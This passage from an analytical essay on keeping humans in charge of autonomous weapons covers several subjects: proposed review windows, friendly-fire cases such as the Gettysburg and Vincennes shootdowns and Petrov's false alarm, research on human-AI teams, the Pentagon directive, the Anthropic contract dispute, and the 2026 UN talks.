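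In five seconds, an attentive supervisor with a clear picture could probably tell a bus from a tank, or see a marker showing friendly troops nearby. But that is less time than the West Point cadets had to identify each aircraft, and less than the nine seconds the officer over Kosovo used to recognize a steeple and act. Five seconds is too short to call an aircraft by radio, ask another battery what it sees, or find out what a building is used for.

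The five-second window might have saved the F-18. A countdown on the screen could have shown the tactical director that his launchers were about to fire, which he did not intend, and he could have stopped them without identifying the target. But he also believed a ballistic missile was on its way, so he might have let the countdown run. For the Tornado, five more seconds would probably have made little difference unless the crew had used them to question the classification, which the Army had not taught them to do.

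The exemption for urgent defence would probably have covered both shootdowns, because both crews thought they were under missile attack. So ARI takes its main examples from a weapon that its own rule might not restrict. The exemption is hard to avoid, since in the earlier example a missile first seen at 20 kilometres leaves the crew less than four seconds. But the exemption means the rule would mostly affect other weapons, such as attack drones.

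The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the five seconds run out. ARI says the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which suggests that the weapon waits for approval. But it also describes the window as a chance to intervene if the machine is wrong, which suggests that the weapon fires unless someone objects. If the link is down, the weapon holds fire under the first reading and attacks unseen under the second. ARI also doesn't say whether windows can overlap. If ten drones each start a five-second window at once, their supervisor has half a second for each.

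The rule would still help whatever the exact number, because a commander who wanted to remove the human decision would have to justify doing so, and Congress would find out. At present, an army can remove that decision without explaining why. Waivers might not stay rare in a major war, however.

For attack drones, the window could be much longer. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only about 140 metres in five seconds, so a delay that short makes almost no difference, and waiting a full minute would use up less than two kilometres of flight. Lawmakers could instead base the minimum on the check the supervisor has to make, allowing a few seconds to recognize a vehicle on an open road and several minutes to find out who is inside a building.

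## Errors that people add and errors that only people catch

Extra time helps only if the supervisor makes a better decision than the weapon would have made alone, and some supervisors make a worse one. They may order an attack that the weapon would not have started, as the Patriot officer did when he brought his launchers to ready. They may also overrule a machine that has identified a target correctly, or hold back a defence that people need, as on the *Stark*, where the crew had its gun on standby a minute before the first missile hit.

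### The cruiser *Gettysburg*

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ship uses Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missile launchers so that a crew can track and attack many targets at once. People chose the targets and ordered the shots, so Aegis was not acting as an autonomous weapon, but the case shows how people can make mistakes when they run a highly automated defence.

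The *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with missiles and drones. A US official told TWZ that the ships shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to its article *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

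The crew's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, used to recognize friendly aircraft, kept failing. Drawing on the redacted investigation that the Navy released in December 2025, Shukla (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that the ship's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. Five more failures and resets occurred in the last five hours before the shootdown, and nobody reported them up the chain of command. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, also went down for about three hours that evening, according to Marine Corps Times. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead had problems too.

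A new shift had just taken over in the room where the crew directs the ship's weapons. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that IFF had failed and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two F/A-18s came in to land on the carrier, the screens showed them as unknown, and the crew took them for Houthi cruise missiles.

When IFF equipment is faulty, a missing reply is much weaker evidence that an object is hostile. In an invented example, 18 friendly aircraft and two missiles are approaching. If IFF gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, an object that does not reply is a missile about 92% of the time. If it gets a reply from only half of them, nine friendly aircraft fail to reply, and a silent object is a missile only 18% of the time. A crew that wrongly believes IFF is working can therefore become far too confident that a silent object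 is a missile.

The ship's crew announced by radio that they were engaging a target and fired a missile at one jet. About 40 seconds later, they fired at the other. Both aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit and survived. The pilot of the second used his afterburners to speed away, and the missile missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

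Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Sailors across the strike group, not just on the *Gettysburg*, had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to the findings in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

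The strike group used command by negation, in which subordinates act on their commander's intent unless a superior stops them. The admiral and his staff were therefore on the loop, but they were supervising a ship's crew rather than a machine. Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a battle in which all systems work and everyone understands the situation, and that the group needed tighter control because of known faults in IFF and the data links. The cruiser's crew had also had little practice with the admiral and his staff. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew took no part in planning the strike.

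It is not clear whether Aegis would have done better without its crew. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the shootdown in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy published its findings. He said the ship's missile system automatically challenges a target before firing and blocks the shot if it gets a valid friendly reply. That safeguard could not work once IFF had failed. He also said ships under attack were to shoot anything they had not positively identified as friendly. An automatic system following that rule would probably have fired at all three jets, whereas one that fired only at objects moving like missiles might have fired at none.

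According to Eyer's sources, some operators on the ship had identified the jet correctly, and one of them reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the report got stuck in the computer system. The press accounts of the investigation do not confirm this. Navy officials did say that a software problem affected IFF across the fleet and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

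The third aircraft is the only one that restraint may have saved, since the second escaped because of its pilot and because the missile's motor had burned out. The published accounts do not explain why the crew held fire on the third. If somebody realized what was happening, then people contained the failure after two wrong shots, as Scharre expects people to do. The crew deserves no credit if the jet simply landed first.

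The two shots also weaken Scharre's argument that human errors tend not to repeat the way software errors do. The argument may hold for thousands of people in different places, but one crew with one false belief made the same mistake twice in under a minute. Something similar may have happened in March 2026, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during the Iran war. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired at all three by mistake. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said days later that the consensus was that a Patriot battery was responsible instead. If the Journal was right, the pilot had to launch each missile himself and still did not stop after the first error.

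Occasionally a machine's failure prevents the harm a human error would have caused. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired missiles at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and they missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

### The cruiser *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, another Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

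The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian-type code, but several crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. One operator also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, perhaps because his equipment had picked up a signal from an aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

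The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought that stress had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously and see the attack it expected, an error the investigators called scenario fulfilment. But the design made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, because the large screens showed its position but not its change in altitude. Operators had to compare successive altitude figures on a small display in the middle of a battle.

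This is a clearer case of people adding an error than the *Gettysburg*, because Aegis had correct data and the crew reported the opposite. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and military aircraft can also send the code Aegis received. Aegis might therefore still have fired if it had been operating alone.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, judged the aircraft better. He later wrote that he had followed it too and concluded that it was not a threat, but his doubts did not stop the *Vincennes* from firing.

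### The warning that Petrov rejected

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

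Petrov's job resembled a weapon supervisor's, although he was not supervising a weapon and could not have launched one. He had a few minutes to decide whether to believe a machine's report of an attack. In later interviews he gave several reasons for doubting it. He had learned that an American first strike would involve a huge number of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which he knew was new. Colleagues who checked the satellites' pictures could not see any missiles, and ground radars did not confirm the launch, although it was too early for them to have detected much.

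The software was built to find bright points that looked like launches. It had no information about why a country would start a nuclear war with five missiles, or about how much its designers had rushed their work. Engineers could have programmed it to flag very small attacks as doubtful, but only if they had thought of this beforehand. Petrov could apply what he knew about strategy to a fault that nobody had described to him.

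Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* both had little time and judged uncertain data by what they expected an attack to look like. This helped Petrov and misled the crew. Petrov's expectation happened to fit the facts. If the Americans had planned to start with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, the same reasoning could have led him to dismiss a real attack.

His success is therefore very weak evidence of how often people catch such errors. Even if he had been a randomly chosen duty officer, one success in one trial would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. He was not randomly chosen, because he became famous for being right. There has also never been a real nuclear missile attack on the Soviet Union or the United States, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have been right every time.

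The harm he prevented is just as uncertain. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, the Soviet Union would have responded only if his superiors had believed him and its leaders had ordered a response before radar showed no incoming missiles. His case is better evidence that people can catch errors that machines weren't designed to catch than that they will do so reliably.

### Arkin's case for machines

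Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Arkin starts with a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Arkin thinks a machine could do better for several reasons. It does not have to protect its own life, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It does not feel fear or want revenge. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it need not distort the data to fit an expected attack, as he thinks happened on the *Vincennes*.

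Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a software component that blocks a lethal action unless it satisfies rules drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. He does not claim that existing machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they are. He expected them to be used first for narrow tasks alongside soldiers.

Some of the evidence on human judgment supports him. In the Israeli experiments on target recommendations, participants who felt more vengeful reportedly approved more strikes. People can also fail to tell a new crew about a fault when shifts change. A machine avoids that problem because it has no shifts, although someone still has to build it to detect the fault.

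Noel Sharkey replies that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. A governor applies its rules to whatever the sensors and software report. If they label a farmer as a fighter, the governor does not apply its rule against shooting civilians. Better image recognition weakens this objection for objects such as tanks, but much less for people whose status depends on what they are doing and why.

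Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes a different reply, that removing emotion removes compassion as well as anger. Scharre gives an example in *Army of None* (2018). When he was a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan, a girl of about five or six walked around his team's position with some goats, apparently reporting the position to Taliban fighters by radio. He believes the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A weapon with perfect sensors and perfect legal rules might have fired. People can also refuse an order to massacre civilians, which a machine that runs whatever rules its commander loads cannot do.

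Scharre warns that in unexpected situations, autonomous systems may make mistakes that people would not have made. If he is right, autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than people on average, as Arkin argues, but their worst errors could still be more harmful than people's.

Arkin compares a machine with a soldier, so his argument also doesn't show how much a supervisor would help. A government that has already chosen the machine needs to know whether the machine would make fewer mistakes with a person checking it, and the best evidence on that comes from outside the military.

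### People and AI against the better of the two

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

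So people usually did better with an AI than without one, but the combination often did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, as a weapon's supervisor does.

Two of the experiments show the pattern in ordinary percentages:

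| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who knew birds could apparently tell when to ignore the AI, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not, so they overruled its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

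This is evidence against the idea that a supervisor always makes a good weapon safer. As targeting software improves, more tasks will resemble detecting fake reviews, where the machine is better than the person and giving the person the final say makes results worse on average. But these experiments did not involve weapons, and they measured average performance, which can fall even while a supervisor reduces the total harm. Many of them also gave the person little or no information that the AI lacked.

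Studies of doctors have had mixed results. In a trial published in the same month as the meta-analysis, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4, a language model, had a median score of 76%, barely higher than the 74% for those who had only the usual reference sources, even though GPT-4 scored 92% by itself.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) got a better result by using a formula to merge independent diagnoses from physicians and several language models on more than 2,000 written cases. Nobody had to look at a model's answer and decide whether to defer to it. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. The researchers attributed this to physicians and models making different mistakes, since physicians often had the right diagnosis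 when the models missed it.

In his 2016 paper, Scharre modeled teamwork between people and machines on "centaur" chess, in which a person plays with a computer's help. For some years such teams could beat both grandmasters and computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one will usually make a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

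The chess example is no longer good evidence that people improve on good machines. But chess is also a poor model of war, because a chess program has complete information about the board. A weapon has only the information its sensors and data links provide, and an enemy tries to deceive them. A person may know something that never reached the weapon.

### When a second judgment lowers total error

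Suppose a weapon and a person each judge whether the same 1,000 objects are enemy targets. The weapon is wrong about 20 and the person about 50. If they have different information, they might both be wrong about five objects. They would disagree about 60, and the weapon would be right about 45 of those. If they look at the same blurred picture, they might both be wrong about 18 objects. They would disagree about 34, and the weapon would be right about 32 of those.

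| How they settle a disagreement | Errors with different information | Errors with the same picture |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon decides | 20 | 20 |
| The person decides | 50 | 50 |
| A further check is right 80% of the time | 17 | 25 |
| A further check is always right | 5 | 18 |

If the person overrules the weapon whenever they disagree, errors rise from 20 to 50, whether the two have different information or the same. Different information creates an opportunity to do better, but someone still has to check which is right, perhaps with a radio call, a second drone or a closer look. To reduce errors at all, that check has to be right in more than 75% of disagreements when the person and the weapon have different information, and in more than 94% when they have the same information. In the second case, even a perfect check removes only two errors.

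An army can avoid having to settle disagreements between the person and the machine by letting the weapon fire only when both judge that the object is an enemy. In the example where the two have different information, this leaves at most five wrong attacks. It also prevents every correct attack among the 60 disputed objects. An army can often accept that loss for a drone hunting lorries, but not for a ship under missile attack.

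Engineers can and should also give the weapon much of the supervisor's separate information, although the supervisor will then have less to add. Some of that information will still arrive in forms nobody planned for, such as a frightened voice on the radio.

Shukla reports that the first F/A-18 had already checked in with approach controllers on the carrier *Truman* when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at it, so the strike group had information that the cruiser's crew lacked. A list of aircraft still waiting to land, on a screen in front of the cruiser's captain, would have contradicted his crew's belief that everyone was back.

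## Whether rules that require supervision hold in war

A person can catch what a weapon's sensors miss only if the army keeps someone supervising the weapon. The Pentagon, treaty negotiators and at least one AI company have written rules about this supervision. Most of these rules require less of it than campaigners want, and armies at war have reasons to abandon even that amount.

### The American directive

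The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a human in the loop or on the loop. A commander who decides where, when and against what to launch a weapon may already have exercised enough judgment. According to Tan, American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment.

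The directive only determines which weapons need an extra review. Lawfare says the belief that it bans certain weapons is a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Pentagon. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Scharre said that the original edition did not settle whether soldiers should be in the loop or on the loop. The 2023 edition did not settle this either.

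Its design requirements are more specific. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators need a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. These requirements mostly concern limits set before launch and the time to halt, and a weapon could meet them without anyone approving its attacks.

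Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, and the 2023 edition extended this exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. A new weapon like the Phalanx or the Patriot would therefore probably not need senior approval, though it would still need testing and a legal review.

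Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Such needs are common in war. In 2019 a spokesperson told the outlet that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Outsiders could not tell whether no weapon had qualified or some had received waivers.

The White House's 90-day deadline for the Pentagon to update its policy passed in September 2026, so a revised directive may change some of these requirements. Tan wanted the update to clarify what counts as a "specific target group", because a weapon that attacks only a group chosen by a person is semi-autonomous. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is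 unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

In its targeting principles, revised in April, the Pentagon goes further than the directive. It warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply any. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx in automatic mode, so the official probably did not count older software as AI.

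The Pentagon also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission, which is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The quoted mission does not mention supervision, but a one-page memo about deadlines is weak evidence of what the command's rules will be.

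### A limit set by a supplier

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried by contract to stop the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It said current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Government lawyers added that the restrictions left commanders uncertain how they could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation.

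Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. Both rulings were in force at the end of September, which was possible because they applied different laws. The law applied in California concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the one applied in Washington covers anyone able to disrupt it, according to PJ Media's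 *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

The cases concerned procurement law and free speech, so they did not establish whether anyone has to supervise a weapon. Anthropic's limit was also narrow, because software that helps people choose targets is not a fully autonomous weapon, however briefly those people look at the targets. The Pentagon went on using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran during the dispute, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. A supplier's refusal keeps a person supervising the weapon only if the military cannot buy or build a substitute.

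### The consensus text of September 2026

A treaty would bind more than one supplier or army. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On the night of 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. The text is not binding, but it affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). After the United States, Russia and some other states insisted on changes, the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design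 and development of weapons. The United States had also sought flexibility on human judgment, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports.

The text leaves open how much control is enough. On the group's last day, Turkey said for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. There, Italy said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply it, and France noted that the text also lacked limits on weapons that change their own mission parameters. Without such limits, software could in principle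 undo the restrictions a commander set before launch.

A Harpy that searches a small area could probably meet the standard as Turkey and Italy read it, even though nobody can call it back. The text therefore supports some form of limited human intervention but does not require live supervision.

The group was clearer about which weapons the text covers. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that this depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers built it for. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it picks the individual targets, the weapon counts as autonomous. On that reading, Tan's swarm would count as autonomous once it could search for any tank in the area.

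### Two more years of talks

The Red Cross and many governments wanted the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva in November, to start negotiations on a treaty. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. According to A News, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "develop".

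Support for a treaty has grown quickly, but the published counts measure different things. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 voting members of the convention. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 at the Review Conference. A News reports that in October 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but a vote there does not commit a state to any particular rule.

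Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. According to a Guardian report cited by Шподарева, Russia obstructed stricter limits at the Review Conference and drew out the talks. The United States also opposed binding rules. It wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges about state practice. Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want such weapons, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

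The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty with firmer limits than the experts agreed on. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an hour later it may be full of civilians, and a weapon sent to look for it would not detect the change. The ICRC also wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

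These are mostly limits on target type, so they would still reduce harm when a link failed or a supervisor was not paying attention. But an agreement in 2028 might not bring them into force. Any party could still block a protocol, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. States could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority can proceed without Russia or the United States, but the resulting treaty might not cover the armies with the most advanced weapons.

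### Why supervision erodes

Submarine warfare is a discouraging precedent. Under a 1936 protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its main protection. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule failed because obeying it made submarines much less useful and much easier to destroy.

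Supervision can have the same effect when the enemy's weapons are faster. In an invented example, two armies' drones fight 100 duels. If both armies require a person to approve each shot, each wins 50. If only one army does, its drones have to wait for approval, and the other army wins 80.

| Duels won by the first army | Second army keeps supervision | Second army drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First army keeps supervision | 50 | 20 |
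| First army drops it | 80 | 50 |

Each army wins 30 more duels by dropping supervision, whatever the other does. Suppose that dropping it also raises an army's wrong attacks from one to four. If both armies care more about winning 30 more duels than about avoiding three wrong attacks, both will drop supervision. Each will then win 50 duels, as before, but make four wrong attacks instead of one. Both would be better off if they both kept a rule requiring supervision, but each would need to believe that the other was keeping it.

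The example applies to fights that can be won or lost in seconds, such as those between drones or between a missile and a ship. A fuel depot will still be there in ten minutes, so the enemy's speed gives an army no reason to drop supervision of attacks on depots.

Jamming also affects slower attacks. An army whose drones abort when they lose their link can recover most of the lost attacks by letting the drones continue to a target that a person has already chosen. If the jamming starts before anyone can choose a target, the only way to use the drones may be to let them search for targets on their own, as some drones in Ukraine reportedly have. An enemy with good jammers can therefore push an army toward less supervision. Reducing supervision may only require changing a software setting, which a unit under pressure could do overnight.

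Armies also run short of trained operators. Suppose an army has 2,000 operators who can each fly five attacks a day, for a total of 10,000 supervised attacks a day. If its factories start to deliver 20,000 drones a day, the army can leave half of them unused, train 2,000 more operators, or have each operator watch two drones at once. The last option is the quickest and probably the cheapest. It also complies with any rule that only requires a person on the loop, although each drone gets half as much attention.

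This kind of erosion is easy to miss because the rule itself doesn't change. If the reports about Lavender are right, a person approved every target, but some reviewers spent 20 seconds on each. ARI's five-second proposal would at least prevent an army from shortening reviews indefinitely without telling anyone.

### Why it may last

Commanders do not want weapons that attack their own troops. If drones hunting vehicles near the front attacked a friendly vehicle by mistake on one flight in 200, a brigade launching 400 flights a day would hit its own side about twice a day. Soldiers would notice within hours and complain to the officer who ordered the flights. Even a supervisor who caught only half of these mistakes would be worth having.

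Armies have acted on this concern. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a small weapon that searched for missile launchers, because leaders feared it would hit the wrong target. After Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, commanders tightened human control in the middle of a war, even though this made the batteries almost useless against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic also rested on the idea that commanders need to know how their software will behave, and they can't be sure of that with a weapon that might attack the wrong vehicle.

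Supervision can also save ammunition, because an operator who recognizes a decoy can avoid wasting a missile on it. This matters more when each missile is expensive. An army may not think saving a $500 drone is worth an operator's time.

But the incentive to avoid friendly fire protects civilians only incidentally. It is strongest near friendly troops, where the link to the weapon is usually also easier to maintain. Deep in enemy territory, a mistaken attack cannot hit the army's own soldiers, and the army may not hear of it or may deny it. Supervision is therefore likely to last longest near the front and disappear first over enemy towns, where most of the people at risk are civilians. The Russian drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia without a link fit this pattern, although their operators apparently wanted to hit the petrol stations anyway.

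Commanders may keep supervision over towns for other reasons, such as fear of prosecution, pressure from allies or concern for the people who live there. These reasons matter more in some armies than in others, and they do little to restrain an army that attacks civilians on purpose.

### What outsiders can check

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but they cannot see whether a person was supervising a weapon. A Patriot air-defense system looks the same in automatic mode as in semi-automatic mode. The wreckage of a drone with an antenna often won't show whether a person was controlling it or its software chose the target after the link dropped.

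An army could hide autonomous targeting by encrypting the weapon's software, which Russia did not do in Zaporizhzhia, and by fitting an antenna it never used, to suggest that a person controlled the weapon. An army that truthfully says a person approved an attack might also be unable to prove it without revealing its radio frequencies, its software and the quality of its cameras.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy. The weapon would record what the operator saw and ordered during each attack. A computer would then calculate a hash from the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of it. The army would keep the record secret but hand over the hash soon after the attack. If someone later challenged the attack, inspectors could ask for the record, recalculate the hash, and check that it matched the one the army had handed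 over.

This would catch an army that rewrote its records after an accusation, but not one that recorded a false approval from the start or left some attacks out. It also can't show whether the person who pressed the button had looked at the target. Records of how long each video was open would help a little, but an operator can leave a video running and look elsewhere. The word "traceability", which states removed from the September text, was one of the few that might have supported demands for such records.

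Rules about what a weapon can do are somewhat easier to check than rules about what a person did. If a treaty banned weapons that target people, a captured drone programmed to target human shapes would be fairly good evidence of a violation. But many kinds of software recognize people for legitimate reasons, such as avoiding them, and an update could make a weapon attack what it was programmed to avoid.

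A rule can still be useful when compliance is hard to verify. Some armies obey rules that nobody can check, and a defector, a leaked order or a captured drone may expose those that don't. But weak verification reduces the reassurance that the armies in the duel example would need. If neither can tell whether the other has dropped supervision, each may try to drop it first.

### Objections that fewer errors do not answer

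Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than people do, because they think a machine should not decide to kill a person. In their view, someone who dies because sensor readings matched a pattern has been treated as a piece of data, and nobody considered whether to spare that person. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made a version of this argument in 2013. Before the Review Conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots again warned of a threat to human dignity (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

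One reply is that ordinary war already fails this test. Artillery crews usually cannot see the people they kill, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. A critic can answer that somebody at least chose where to aim the gun, but somebody also chooses where an autonomous weapon searches, so the difference is one of degree. It is larger for a weapon that searches a large area for hours than for one that attacks a single street five minutes after a person has looked at it.

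Another reply is that autonomous weapons might save civilians. If a machine would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, refusing to use it means five more people die, and those five might care more about living than about whether a human or a machine decided whom to kill. This reply is strong if the machine would kill fewer civilians, but nobody has yet shown that for a weapon that targets people in combat. A critic may also hold that some acts are wrong even when they save lives.

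A brief human role does not clearly satisfy the objection either. An operator who spends a few seconds on a target has hardly considered the person's life. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks if the supervisor does nothing, so possibly nobody decides to kill. The objection supports either requiring a careful human decision or, as the ICRC proposes, prohibiting autonomous attacks on people. It has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles.

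A separate objection, made by the philosopher Robert Sparrow in 2007, is that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. He argued that the programmers did not choose the target, the commander could not predict it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Some states want new rules to close such gaps because the law of war places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, as In den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. Russia and the United States think existing law is enough.

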